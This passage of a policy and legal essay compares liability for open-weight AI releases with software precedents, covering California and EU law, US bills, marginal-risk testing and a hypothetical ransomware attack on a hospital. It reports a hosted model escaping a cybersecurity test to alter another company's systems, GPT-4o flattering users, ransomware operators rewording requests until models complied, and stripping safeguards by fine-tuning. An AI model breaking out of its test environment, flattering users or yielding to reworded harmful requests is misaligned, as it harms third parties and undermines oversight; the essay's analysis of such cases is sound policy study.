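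Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by cost and size, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The veto therefore left the argument about derivatives unresolved.

Of the software precedents, the duty of care in negligence is the closest to SB 1047. An early version of the bill was more like a licence. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, that version let a developer avoid the bill's duties by determining that a model could not cause massive harm and filing its reasons with a new state office. Later amendments removed both the exemption and the office.

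### What survived in SB 53

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law and that provisions on liability were dropped.

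SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as launching a hosted service. The law applies only to developers that have themselves used enough computing power to pass the threshold, which excludes nearly everyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model. It also drops the earlier rule on derivatives, and it does not make the developer that released the model answer for what those people do.

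New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the maximum a company can owe for incidents under the three states' laws is between $1 million and $3 million. These penalties are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on training. A bipartisan federal draft from June 2026 would have allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

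SB 53 is a weak version of a duty of care, because it requires a laboratory to describe its precautions but doesn't require them to be adequate. It may matter more in a negligence suit, where a laboratory's failure to follow its own published framework would be evidence of carelessness.

### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU AI Act, which is binding in every member state, has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Every provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of its training data. Providers normally also have to write technical documentation for regulators and companies that build on the model.

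An open-source release is exempt from the documentation duties if the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025 exclude licences that forbid commercial use or deny access to companies with very many users. Meta's Llama 3.2 licence would not qualify because it restricts such companies. The exemption affects only the provider's dealings with regulators. A victim's claim for compensation depends on separate law, including the Product Liability Directive.

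A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can argue to the Commission that a model over the threshold poses no systemic risk, but publishing the weights is not enough to prove it. The Act's preamble lists "the potential to remove guardrails" among the factors that influence systemic risk, which suggests that publishing the weights can increase the risk.

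This is a duty of care enforced by a regulator instead of by victims. A provider doesn't need permission to publish a model, but the Commission can later order it to restrict or recall the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For published weights, the fine is the more serious threat, because a recall would come too late to remove copies people had already downloaded.

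### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The new provider's duties then cover only the modification. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act.

Very few people will ever reach that level. Meta used about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, so a modifier would need almost 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word. Fine-tuning the whole model on 100 million tokens therefore takes

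6 × (405 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations,

which is about 50,000 times too little.

The rule does not apply to hospitals and small companies that adapt a model for their own work, or to someone who strips out a model's safeguards, which takes far less computing than the rule's threshold. The original provider has to consider the removal of safeguards in its risk assessment, but it does not become the provider of the stripped version. In practice, there may be nobody with a provider's duties for that version as a model. The Act's separate rules on AI systems can still apply if somebody builds it into a product, such as a tool for screening job applicants.

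SB 1047 would have made the original developer responsible for nearly all modified versions of a model, while the EU rule leaves many of them with no responsible provider. The EU rule is easier to comply with, because a developer can test a model before publishing it but cannot inspect what thousands of people later do to it. Its weakness is that it depends entirely on the quality of those tests.

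In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay its rules on high-risk uses of AI. The amendments would not change the open-source exemption, the rule that systemic-risk models lose it, or the duties that then apply to those models.

### Why the American review left out open models

In 2026 the Trump administration set up a safety review for advanced models, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese. MacCarthy, writing in August, called the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refused to cooperate could face export controls or some other penalty. The June directive against Anthropic was an earlier example of what such a penalty might be. The review works somewhat like a licence, though no statute requires it.

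The exclusion seems to have resulted partly from the Nvidia-led campaign, including an open letter, against restricting Chinese open models. Masnick (2026), who writes the blog Techdirt, notes that OpenAI and Google signed the letter only after their absence drew attention, and that Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, did not sign. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI had advocated licensing powerful models in 2023.

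The campaign argued that open models increase competition and let small companies adapt AI to specialised work. MacCarthy agrees that this is a reason not to ban them, but he doesn't think it justifies leaving them untested. A more direct argument for the exclusion is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless if anyone can remove them in minutes. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered.

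MacCarthy replies that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or distilling it into another model. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since the host of a closed model can watch for abuse and close accounts. MacCarthy's example of Meta is better. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exclusion, Muse Spark 1.2 would skip the review, even though Meta could never take back the weights once it published them.

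A review can also test more than safeguards, although the argument about removable safeguards assumes otherwise. Evaluators can remove the safeguards first and measure what the model can do without them, which is the most useful thing for a government to know before anyone publishes the weights. MacCarthy adds that Beijing would have more reason to cooperate on AI safety if Chinese models had to pass the review to enter the American market.

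### The bills of autumn 2026

Several proposals in Congress respond to incidents involving AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The best-known incidents involved closed models, so the sponsors were mainly thinking of developers that still controlled their models when the incidents occurred.

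| Proposal | Who would be bound | What would trigger it | Versions modified by others | Open releases spared | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act, House discussion draft | Frontier developers | Deploying a model, or its unintended action against a third party | Disputed | None reported | Licence, with liability for harm added |
| CLAIM Act, House draft | AI developers | Harm to a third party | Depends on who counts as the developer | None reported | Duty of care |
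| Hawley-Murphy bill, Senate | Operators and developers of AI agents | A hacking incident | Depends on who counts as the developer | None reported | Intent rule, if it requires intent |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Developers of the most advanced models | Designing and releasing such a model | No published rule when the terms emerged | Less advanced models | Duty of care, with a power to block |

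None of these was law in early December. None closely follows section 1201's ban on tools for breaking copy protection, because they depend on a model's abilities or the harm it does, not the purpose it was made for.

### Would the SAFE AI Act require permission to publish?

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) and Don Beyer (a Virginia Democrat) wrote the SAFE AI Act. Their plan, which Jacobs's office described in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), includes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. It leaves states free to adopt stronger rules. They released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

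Critics say the draft would make developers get permission before publishing weights and would make them liable for versions that others later fine-tune. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) instead describes a draft under which government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before deployment, models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. It attributes a full licensing system, with approval required before release, to a separate bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act.

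Licensing and a power to block differ most when officials do nothing. A developer that needs a licence has to wait, while one subject only to a power to block can publish once it has met the standards and the tests are over. On this account, the critics are wrong about the formal rule but have a point about its effect. A developer would still have to satisfy the government before release, and officials would have a strong reason to block a doubtful release because nobody can withdraw published weights.

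The critics' claim about fine-tuned versions is harder to judge. Hashim and colleagues say the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An obvious example is an agent that breaks into a company while doing an innocent task for its user. Whether a fraudster's model-written emails count is less clear and depends on whose intention matters, since the user intended them but the developer did not. If a stranger's fine-tuning caused the break-in, a court would also have to decide whether the altered model was still the original developer's. Neither the sponsors' statement nor Hashim and colleagues' account mentions fine-tuned versions, so they neither support the claim nor rule it out. The answer will depend on how the bill defines a developer and its model.

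Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, most of it would not take effect for 18 months, though the emergency power would begin almost immediately. If open-weight models stayed about three months behind the best closed ones, they would match today's best closed models more than a year before the ordinary tests began.

### Lawsuits, hacking and a duty of care

The CLAIM Act relies instead on lawsuits. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts drafted it to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm and to make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* dates the draft to 7 October, the same day as a separate Senate framework on catastrophic risks.

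An agent built on an open model may combine one company's weights, another company's software and someone else's instructions. A victim who cannot tell which of them caused the harm gains little from a new right to sue, unless the law also specifies how to divide liability.

A bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would go further by holding both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. One company often both develops and operates a hosted agent, but the operator of an open-weight model may be unknown to the developer that released it.

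A releaser's liability therefore depends heavily on the state of mind that such an offence requires. Taylor Huddleston, who wrote the remote-control program NanoCore, went to prison after admitting that he intended to help customers break into computers. A bill that required the same intent would add little to the existing law of aiding and abetting. If a crime by a stranger's agent were enough to convict the releaser, someone who published a model for ordinary programming could be guilty because another person used it to attack a bank. That rule would be much harsher than the one American law has applied to people who write hacking tools.

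Senate Majority Leader John Thune was negotiating a broader bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on the bill's terms, from before the senators had published any text. Under the reported terms, companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court.

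A duty about design suits open-weight releases fairly well, because a releaser has to take nearly all its precautions before publication. The right to go to court would also address one of the objections the *Bernstein* judges raised to the encryption rules. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with models advanced enough to be covered, which suggests that most open releases would have fallen below the threshold in September.

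Unlike the SAFE AI Act, the Senate draft would override state AI laws. That could remove SB 53's reporting duties, but a releaser would care more about whether it also blocked ordinary negligence suits. If a federal duty enforced only by the government replaced state tort law, an injured person would have no claim. If state tort law remained in force, that person would have two possible sources of evidence.

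### A safe harbour from antitrust law

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an incentive for American laboratories to publish more model weights. Leading laboratories want Congress to grant them a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as theft and distillation of their models. Under the proposal, they would in return commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

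The "safe harbour" in this proposal protects laboratories from antitrust law, not from liability for downstream misuse. A laboratory that joined would still be subject to negligence and criminal law if someone used its weights to attack a hospital.

The bargain would bind only laboratories that chose the antitrust protection, and it would not make them responsible for versions that others fine-tuned. Because it requires open releases, there is no reason to exempt them. Its closest software precedent is a licence, because a model would have to pass an evaluation before publication, though a laboratory could avoid this condition by giving up the protection.

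The institute bases its case on competition with China. Developers increasingly start with Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek because American companies release open models unpredictably. A release schedule would fix that, but it would also put pressure on evaluators. If a laboratory had to publish a model by June to keep its antitrust protection, a failed test in May would put that protection at risk, and the evaluators would need enough independence to fail the model anyway.

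## How far the comparison with AI models holds

A company that publishes model weights loses control of the copies, just as the maintainer of a code library does. The two differ in most other legally relevant respects, and some of the differences help the company.

### Who makes the tool, and what it is for

Most open-source projects have a single maintainer, while training a large model takes a company's money. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) estimate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that training Meta's Llama 2 models cost about $6 million, based on 3.3 million hours of chip time at $1.80 an hour. Today's leading models cost far more. The case for sparing unpaid maintainers from negligence claims therefore gives little reason to spare Amazon or Meta.

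The lesson of PGP also applies less well to AI models because they have few producers. A government could not watch every programmer able to write an encryption program, but it can list the companies able to train a leading model. Some of those companies are in China and France, though, where an American licence rule has little force. One person can also afford to fine-tune a model, so someone who publishes a fine-tuned version is still much like a software maintainer.

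A model's breadth of use helps its releaser's case. DeCSS only unscrambled DVDs, and the Tornado Cash pools only hid payments. When Amazon (2026) published the weights of its coding model Ergo on 1 December, its demonstrations included a chess program, an image of starlight bending around a black hole and a weekend's customer emails sorted by urgency. Such a model is more like a compiler than a DVD descrambler. This makes the DeCSS orders and the Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev weaker precedents against a releaser, and the Betamax rule and *Cox* easier to rely on. But a model with more uses can also be misused in more ways. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and hardly any code library could be used for all seven.

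### What attackers and defenders can do with it

An exploit framework needs an operator who knows roughly what to do next, whereas a coding model can suggest the next step, write the missing code and explain the error message. This makes someone who releases a model less like someone who maintains an exploit framework. It also makes SATAN, the 1995 scanner that reported weaknesses but left the break-in to the user, a less reassuring precedent.

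Anyone trying to misuse the largest models faces a different obstacle. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and fine-tuning these models takes considerable computing power and expertise, so misuse is likely to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models. However, a successful ransomware gang is fairly well resourced, and a model is cheap to use once it is running. Amazon reports that Ergo cost an average of $1.41 per task on Amazon's own software engineering test.

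Open-weight models and ordinary published software are most alike in that neither can be recalled, which is also the feature that gets the most attention in arguments about open weights. Nobody could recall PGP or DeCSS. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's releases from 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. On this point a releaser is in the same position as a software maintainer, so irreversibility doesn't weaken any of the precedents. The difference is in how much harm an irreversible mistake could do.

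A model is harder to defend against than a published exploit. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, the exploit stops working on every machine with the fix, but a coding model can be used to look for another flaw. Some misuse, such as making fake intimate pictures of a woman, doesn't depend on a software flaw, so no update can protect her from it. The argument that publishing exploits leads to repairs therefore applies only partly to model weights.

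The comparison holds in part, because a hospital's security staff can run the same model on their own systems. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, discusses a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Uren's reading, the agencies no longer think powerful hacking abilities can be kept from malicious users. If they are right, faster defence matters more than secrecy.

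A model is harder to repair than a software library. A library's maintainer can merge a stranger's fix, but Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot confidently correct a model's underlying faults without its training data. They have to go back to the original developer, as a customer of a closed product would. The usual claim that many volunteers make open software safer is therefore weaker for models, though outsiders can still find and report faults.

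### What the releaser can know, and what could go wrong

Unlike Jon Johansen with DeCSS, a model's developer has to test it to learn what it can do, because training can produce abilities that nobody planned. A laboratory with a report showing that its model can break into a corporate network knows more about the danger than most software maintainers know about the dangers of their code. It still does not know of any particular crime, so *Cox* and the gun makers' victory over Mexico still mostly apply on intent. The negligence precedents are weaker, because such a report makes it harder to argue, as software authors once could, that a criminal's act was unforeseeable. Testing also has limits, since researchers do not yet know how to estimate rigorously the worst that a modified model could do, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

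The worst outcome in the Betamax and *Cox* cases was a great deal of unpaid copying. People worry that a future model could help someone start an epidemic or shut down a power grid. Harm on that scale would not change the meaning of intent, but it would greatly increase the loss *L* in Learned Hand's test for carelessness and give a government a stronger interest to assert in a First Amendment case. The copyright cases are weak guides to such a risk. PGP is a better guide, because the government feared for national security and still lost the argument in practice. But encryption mostly hid what attackers were saying, while a capable model might help them carry out the attack.

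### Marginal risk

How much these differences matter depends on what a release adds. Kapoor and colleagues introduced the idea of marginal risk to this debate because people were reaching opposite conclusions from the same facts. An open language model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet. They proposed six steps for assessing any one kind of misuse:

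1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. List the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of the seven earlier studies examined left out or only partly completed some of these steps. As a result, none of the six could show by itself that open models had increased the danger, though these gaps did not make the studies wrong.

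They then judged the marginal risk in two cases. They considered it low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, including Metasploit, and defenders could use the same ones. A closed model's host would also struggle to tell a criminal looking for flaws from a security tester. They considered the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images, even though Photoshop had existed for decades and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women using older methods. A fine-tuned open model let people without any skill make images of a particular person, often on a phone or laptop, and there was no good way to stop this.

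The first judgement rested on the assumption that attackers and defenders would keep their relative positions as models improved, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had used an open model successfully in this way. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox in October 2026 were part of a test by researchers, not the work of criminals, but they make the judgement of "low" hard to defend without new evidence.

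Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or deal with unforeseen dangers. Another difficulty is the choice of baseline. Suppose five companies each publish a model in turn, and each model raises the yearly chance of some attack by one percentage point over the model before it. Every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the chance is now five points higher than before the first release. Comparing a new model with the latest open model is fair to the company releasing it, but a government deciding on a general rule needs to compare the risk with what it was before any of the models were released.

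### Misuse that investigators have documented

The strongest evidence still concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also cite thousands of language models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and some built for malicious tasks. That count measures the supply of such language models rather than how many of their users go on to harm anyone, and many users probably want fiction or fewer refusals.

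The cybercrime evidence from autumn 2026 provides little information about open weights. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes files that the security firm SOCRadar found on an unprotected server. Affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen, had targeted an estimated 62 organisations. An AI agent carried out the intrusions while a human approved each step. The server held 8,257 messages from 133 sessions. The agent program, OpenCode, was open-source, but the models behind it were commercial. The criminals reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. When a model refused, the operator reworded the request.

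A month later the security firm CloudSEK found a similar server belonging to an affiliate of the Rhysida ransomware group. Its operator also used OpenCode, and kept notes on what each session had achieved for use in the next. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) reports that most of the operator's attempts failed. A scan of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed victim, and the successes came from leaked passwords and a single unpatched program. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes an attack in which a person and an AI agent shared the work, the first such attack the security company Bitdefender had investigated.

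These cases show that ransomware criminals now use AI agents in real attacks, but not that open weights made the attacks possible. In the SOCRadar case, the attackers used hosted models even though the hosts could close their accounts, which is evidence against assuming that hosted access is safe. OpenCode, a conventional open-source program, appears in both the SOCRadar and the CloudSEK investigations. Investigators may be missing open-weight misuse, because a gang that runs a model on its own machines leaves no records with a host. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* accordingly treats the size of the added risk as unsettled.

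### Testing the model an attacker would make

Before 2025, developers who published weights usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) point out that this measures the released version, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, they tried to build the most dangerous versions of it they could.

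They imagined an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars who could not train such a model from scratch. One modified version no longer refused requests. Others were trained further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. The team then compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" danger level, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

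The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally slightly more capable than the other open models. In separate tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3 on hacking tests, which used competition puzzles and five simulated networks.

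OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains how the company used these results to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could push the model to the "High" level, and OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that an attacker could not. The second was whether publication would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and the company found that on most of the biology tests another open model already scored about as well.

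This is the best published example of a marginal-risk test, but it has clear limits. OpenAI did not modify the rival models, so it probably understated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. Total capability can also be high even when a new model adds little to it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that on one of the biology tests the best models, open and closed, came within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The tests also measured models' answers to questions, not people's attempts to make something in a laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information for a biological attack, but those studies used far weaker models than today's.

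Outsiders had no say in OpenAI's decision. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable tests. The developers of the Swiss model Apertus went further than OpenAI in one respect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests for chemical, biological and other dangers on versions without refusals, and early access for a commercial security firm, the Swiss military's cyber centre and the government laboratory at Spiez. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still calls such testing uncommon.

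Refusals have some value. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Safety training would not have stopped a skilled gang, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the motive to remove safeguards. Leaving safeguards out therefore makes misuse easier for people who would otherwise have given up.

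### Three views of the releaser's responsibility

Dries Buytaert argues from his experience as the founder of Drupal, an open-source program for running websites. If someone builds a fraudulent site with Drupal, the site's owner is responsible, because the owner controls what it says. Drupal's security team answers for how it handles reported flaws, because it controls that process. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) applies the same division to AI. The developer controls training, testing and the decision to release. A repository controls its checks on the files. A company that builds a product controls which data and tools the model can reach and when a person must approve an action. Users answer for deliberate misuse.

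Buytaert once wanted a software regulator modelled on the one for medicines, but now prefers the comparison with cars, where manufacturers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers each have their own duties. He would block a release only on clear evidence that it would make a catastrophe much easier to cause than it is with what people can already use, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

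His scheme works well for accidents. If a company's agent deletes a hospital's records, the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever gave the agent permission to delete them. The scheme works less well for crime, because the product builder may then be a criminal gang, which will not add an approval step to protect its victims.

That gap is the best reason to treat release as the choice that matters. Everyone after the releaser may be anonymous, careless or hostile, so the releaser is the last party in a position to take reliable precautions. Waiting also keeps more options open, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are public. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem and conclude that a developer should act on weaker signs of danger before an open release than before a hosted one. Buytaert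 accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restriction, but replies that a restriction may only move the release to another country. That is a serious objection to a national ban, but a company should still ask whether its own release is careless. Waiting also denies the model to everyone who could have used it.

A third group would make the duty depend on what a model can do. Özcan and colleagues would leave most models fully open, and offer the most dangerous ones only to verified researchers or inside a controlled environment where users never receive the weights. They compare this to medical databases that share sensitive records only with approved scientists. In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) would restrict specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models, and give developers who follow good practice a safe harbour from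 liability. Casper and colleagues add that partial access lets a developer watch for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans.

Staged release deals with irreversibility more directly than Buytaert's scheme and deprives the public of less than a ban would, but it is hard to carry out. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved users in 2023, and they were soon on the open internet. Dangerous abilities are also difficult to separate from useful ones, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The three views differ less than they seem to. Buytaert's exception for catastrophic models is a capability threshold, and most advocates of staged release would leave ordinary models alone. The disagreement is mainly about how much evidence of danger should be enough to delay publication, and who should have to produce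 it.

### The hospital, the stranger and the gang

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a general coding model much like Ergo. The company has tested modified versions and found that they add little to what people can already download. A stranger in another state fine-tunes the model to break into networks and posts the result on a public website. A criminal gang runs that version on its own machines, locks a hospital's computers and demands a ransom. A patient suffers lasting harm because an operation is delayed.

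The table gives the likely results as of December 2026. The results are based on American law, except for the ban on hacking tools, since the United States has no general ban of that kind.

| Test | Company | Stranger | Gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | None needed for published weights | None needed for a public posting | Does not matter to the attack |
| Free speech | Untested defence if a law bans publication; little help against a negligence claim | Weaker, because the file's purpose is to break into networks | No defence to extortion |
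| Tool ban | Outside bans on tools made mainly for crime; some risk under Britain's looser test | Guilty in many countries if he intended criminal use | Guilty of the attack itself, so the ban adds little |
| Intent | Not liable | Liable if he meant to help criminals and the file helped this attack | Guilty as the main offender |
| Service operator | Does not apply, since it runs nothing for the gang | Does not apply if he only posted the file | May commit money laundering when it moves the ransom |
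| Negligence | Probably not liable, because it tested and added little risk | Stronger claim, if anyone can find him | Liable for deliberate harm, if anyone can find its members |

The results match Buytaert's division of responsibility fairly closely, but victims may not follow it when deciding whom to sue. The gang is guilty on almost any legal theory but is probably abroad, and the stranger may be anonymous or poor. Only the company is easy to find and has money, so the hospital's lawyers will concentrate on negligence, where the law is least settled. The injured patient has a better claim than the hospital, which may be unable to recover purely financial losses. Both would need to identify the model, which might be easier if the gang is careless. The Rhysida affiliate, for example, left its working files open to the internet.

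Now change one fact about the company at a time, and leave everything else as it was.

| Test | It also hosts the model, and the gang uses an account | It advertises the model for extortion | It ignored a failed safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licence | Commerce might try to restrict foreign access, as it did with Anthropic | No change | No change |
| Free speech | No change | Weaker | Weaker, because the danger is documented |
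| Tool ban | No change | Much greater risk | Greater risk in Britain |
| Intent | Possibly liable if it knew about the gang and kept serving it | Probably liable if the advertisement contributed to the attack | No change |
| Service operator | Now relevant, by analogy with Tornado Cash | No change | No change |
| Negligence | Stronger claim | Stronger claim | Much stronger claim |

Hosting matters only if the gang uses the hosted service. If it still runs the stranger's version on its own machines, the company's website has nothing to do with the attack and the first table still applies. If the gang has an account, the company has records, a way to cut it off and perhaps payments from it. The hospital could then ask why nobody at the company noticed. Continuing to take payments after a specific warning begins to resemble the conduct for which Roman Storm was tried, though merely failing to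 notice is not intent.

An advertisement can create liability even though the company has no contact with the gang. The hospital or a prosecutor could link the advertisement to this attack by showing that it led the stranger or the gang to choose the model.

The failed test is the hardest variation. The company knows from it that the model is dangerous in general, but not that this gang will attack this hospital, so the intent test gives the same answer as before. In negligence the answer may reverse. The company can no longer call the attack unforeseeable, and a jury will see that it had a warning and could simply have delayed publication. The patient must still prove that the delay would have made a difference. That may be fairly easy if the failed test showed an ability that no other downloadable model had. But if three rival models would have failed the same test, the company can argue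 that the gang would have used one of those instead.
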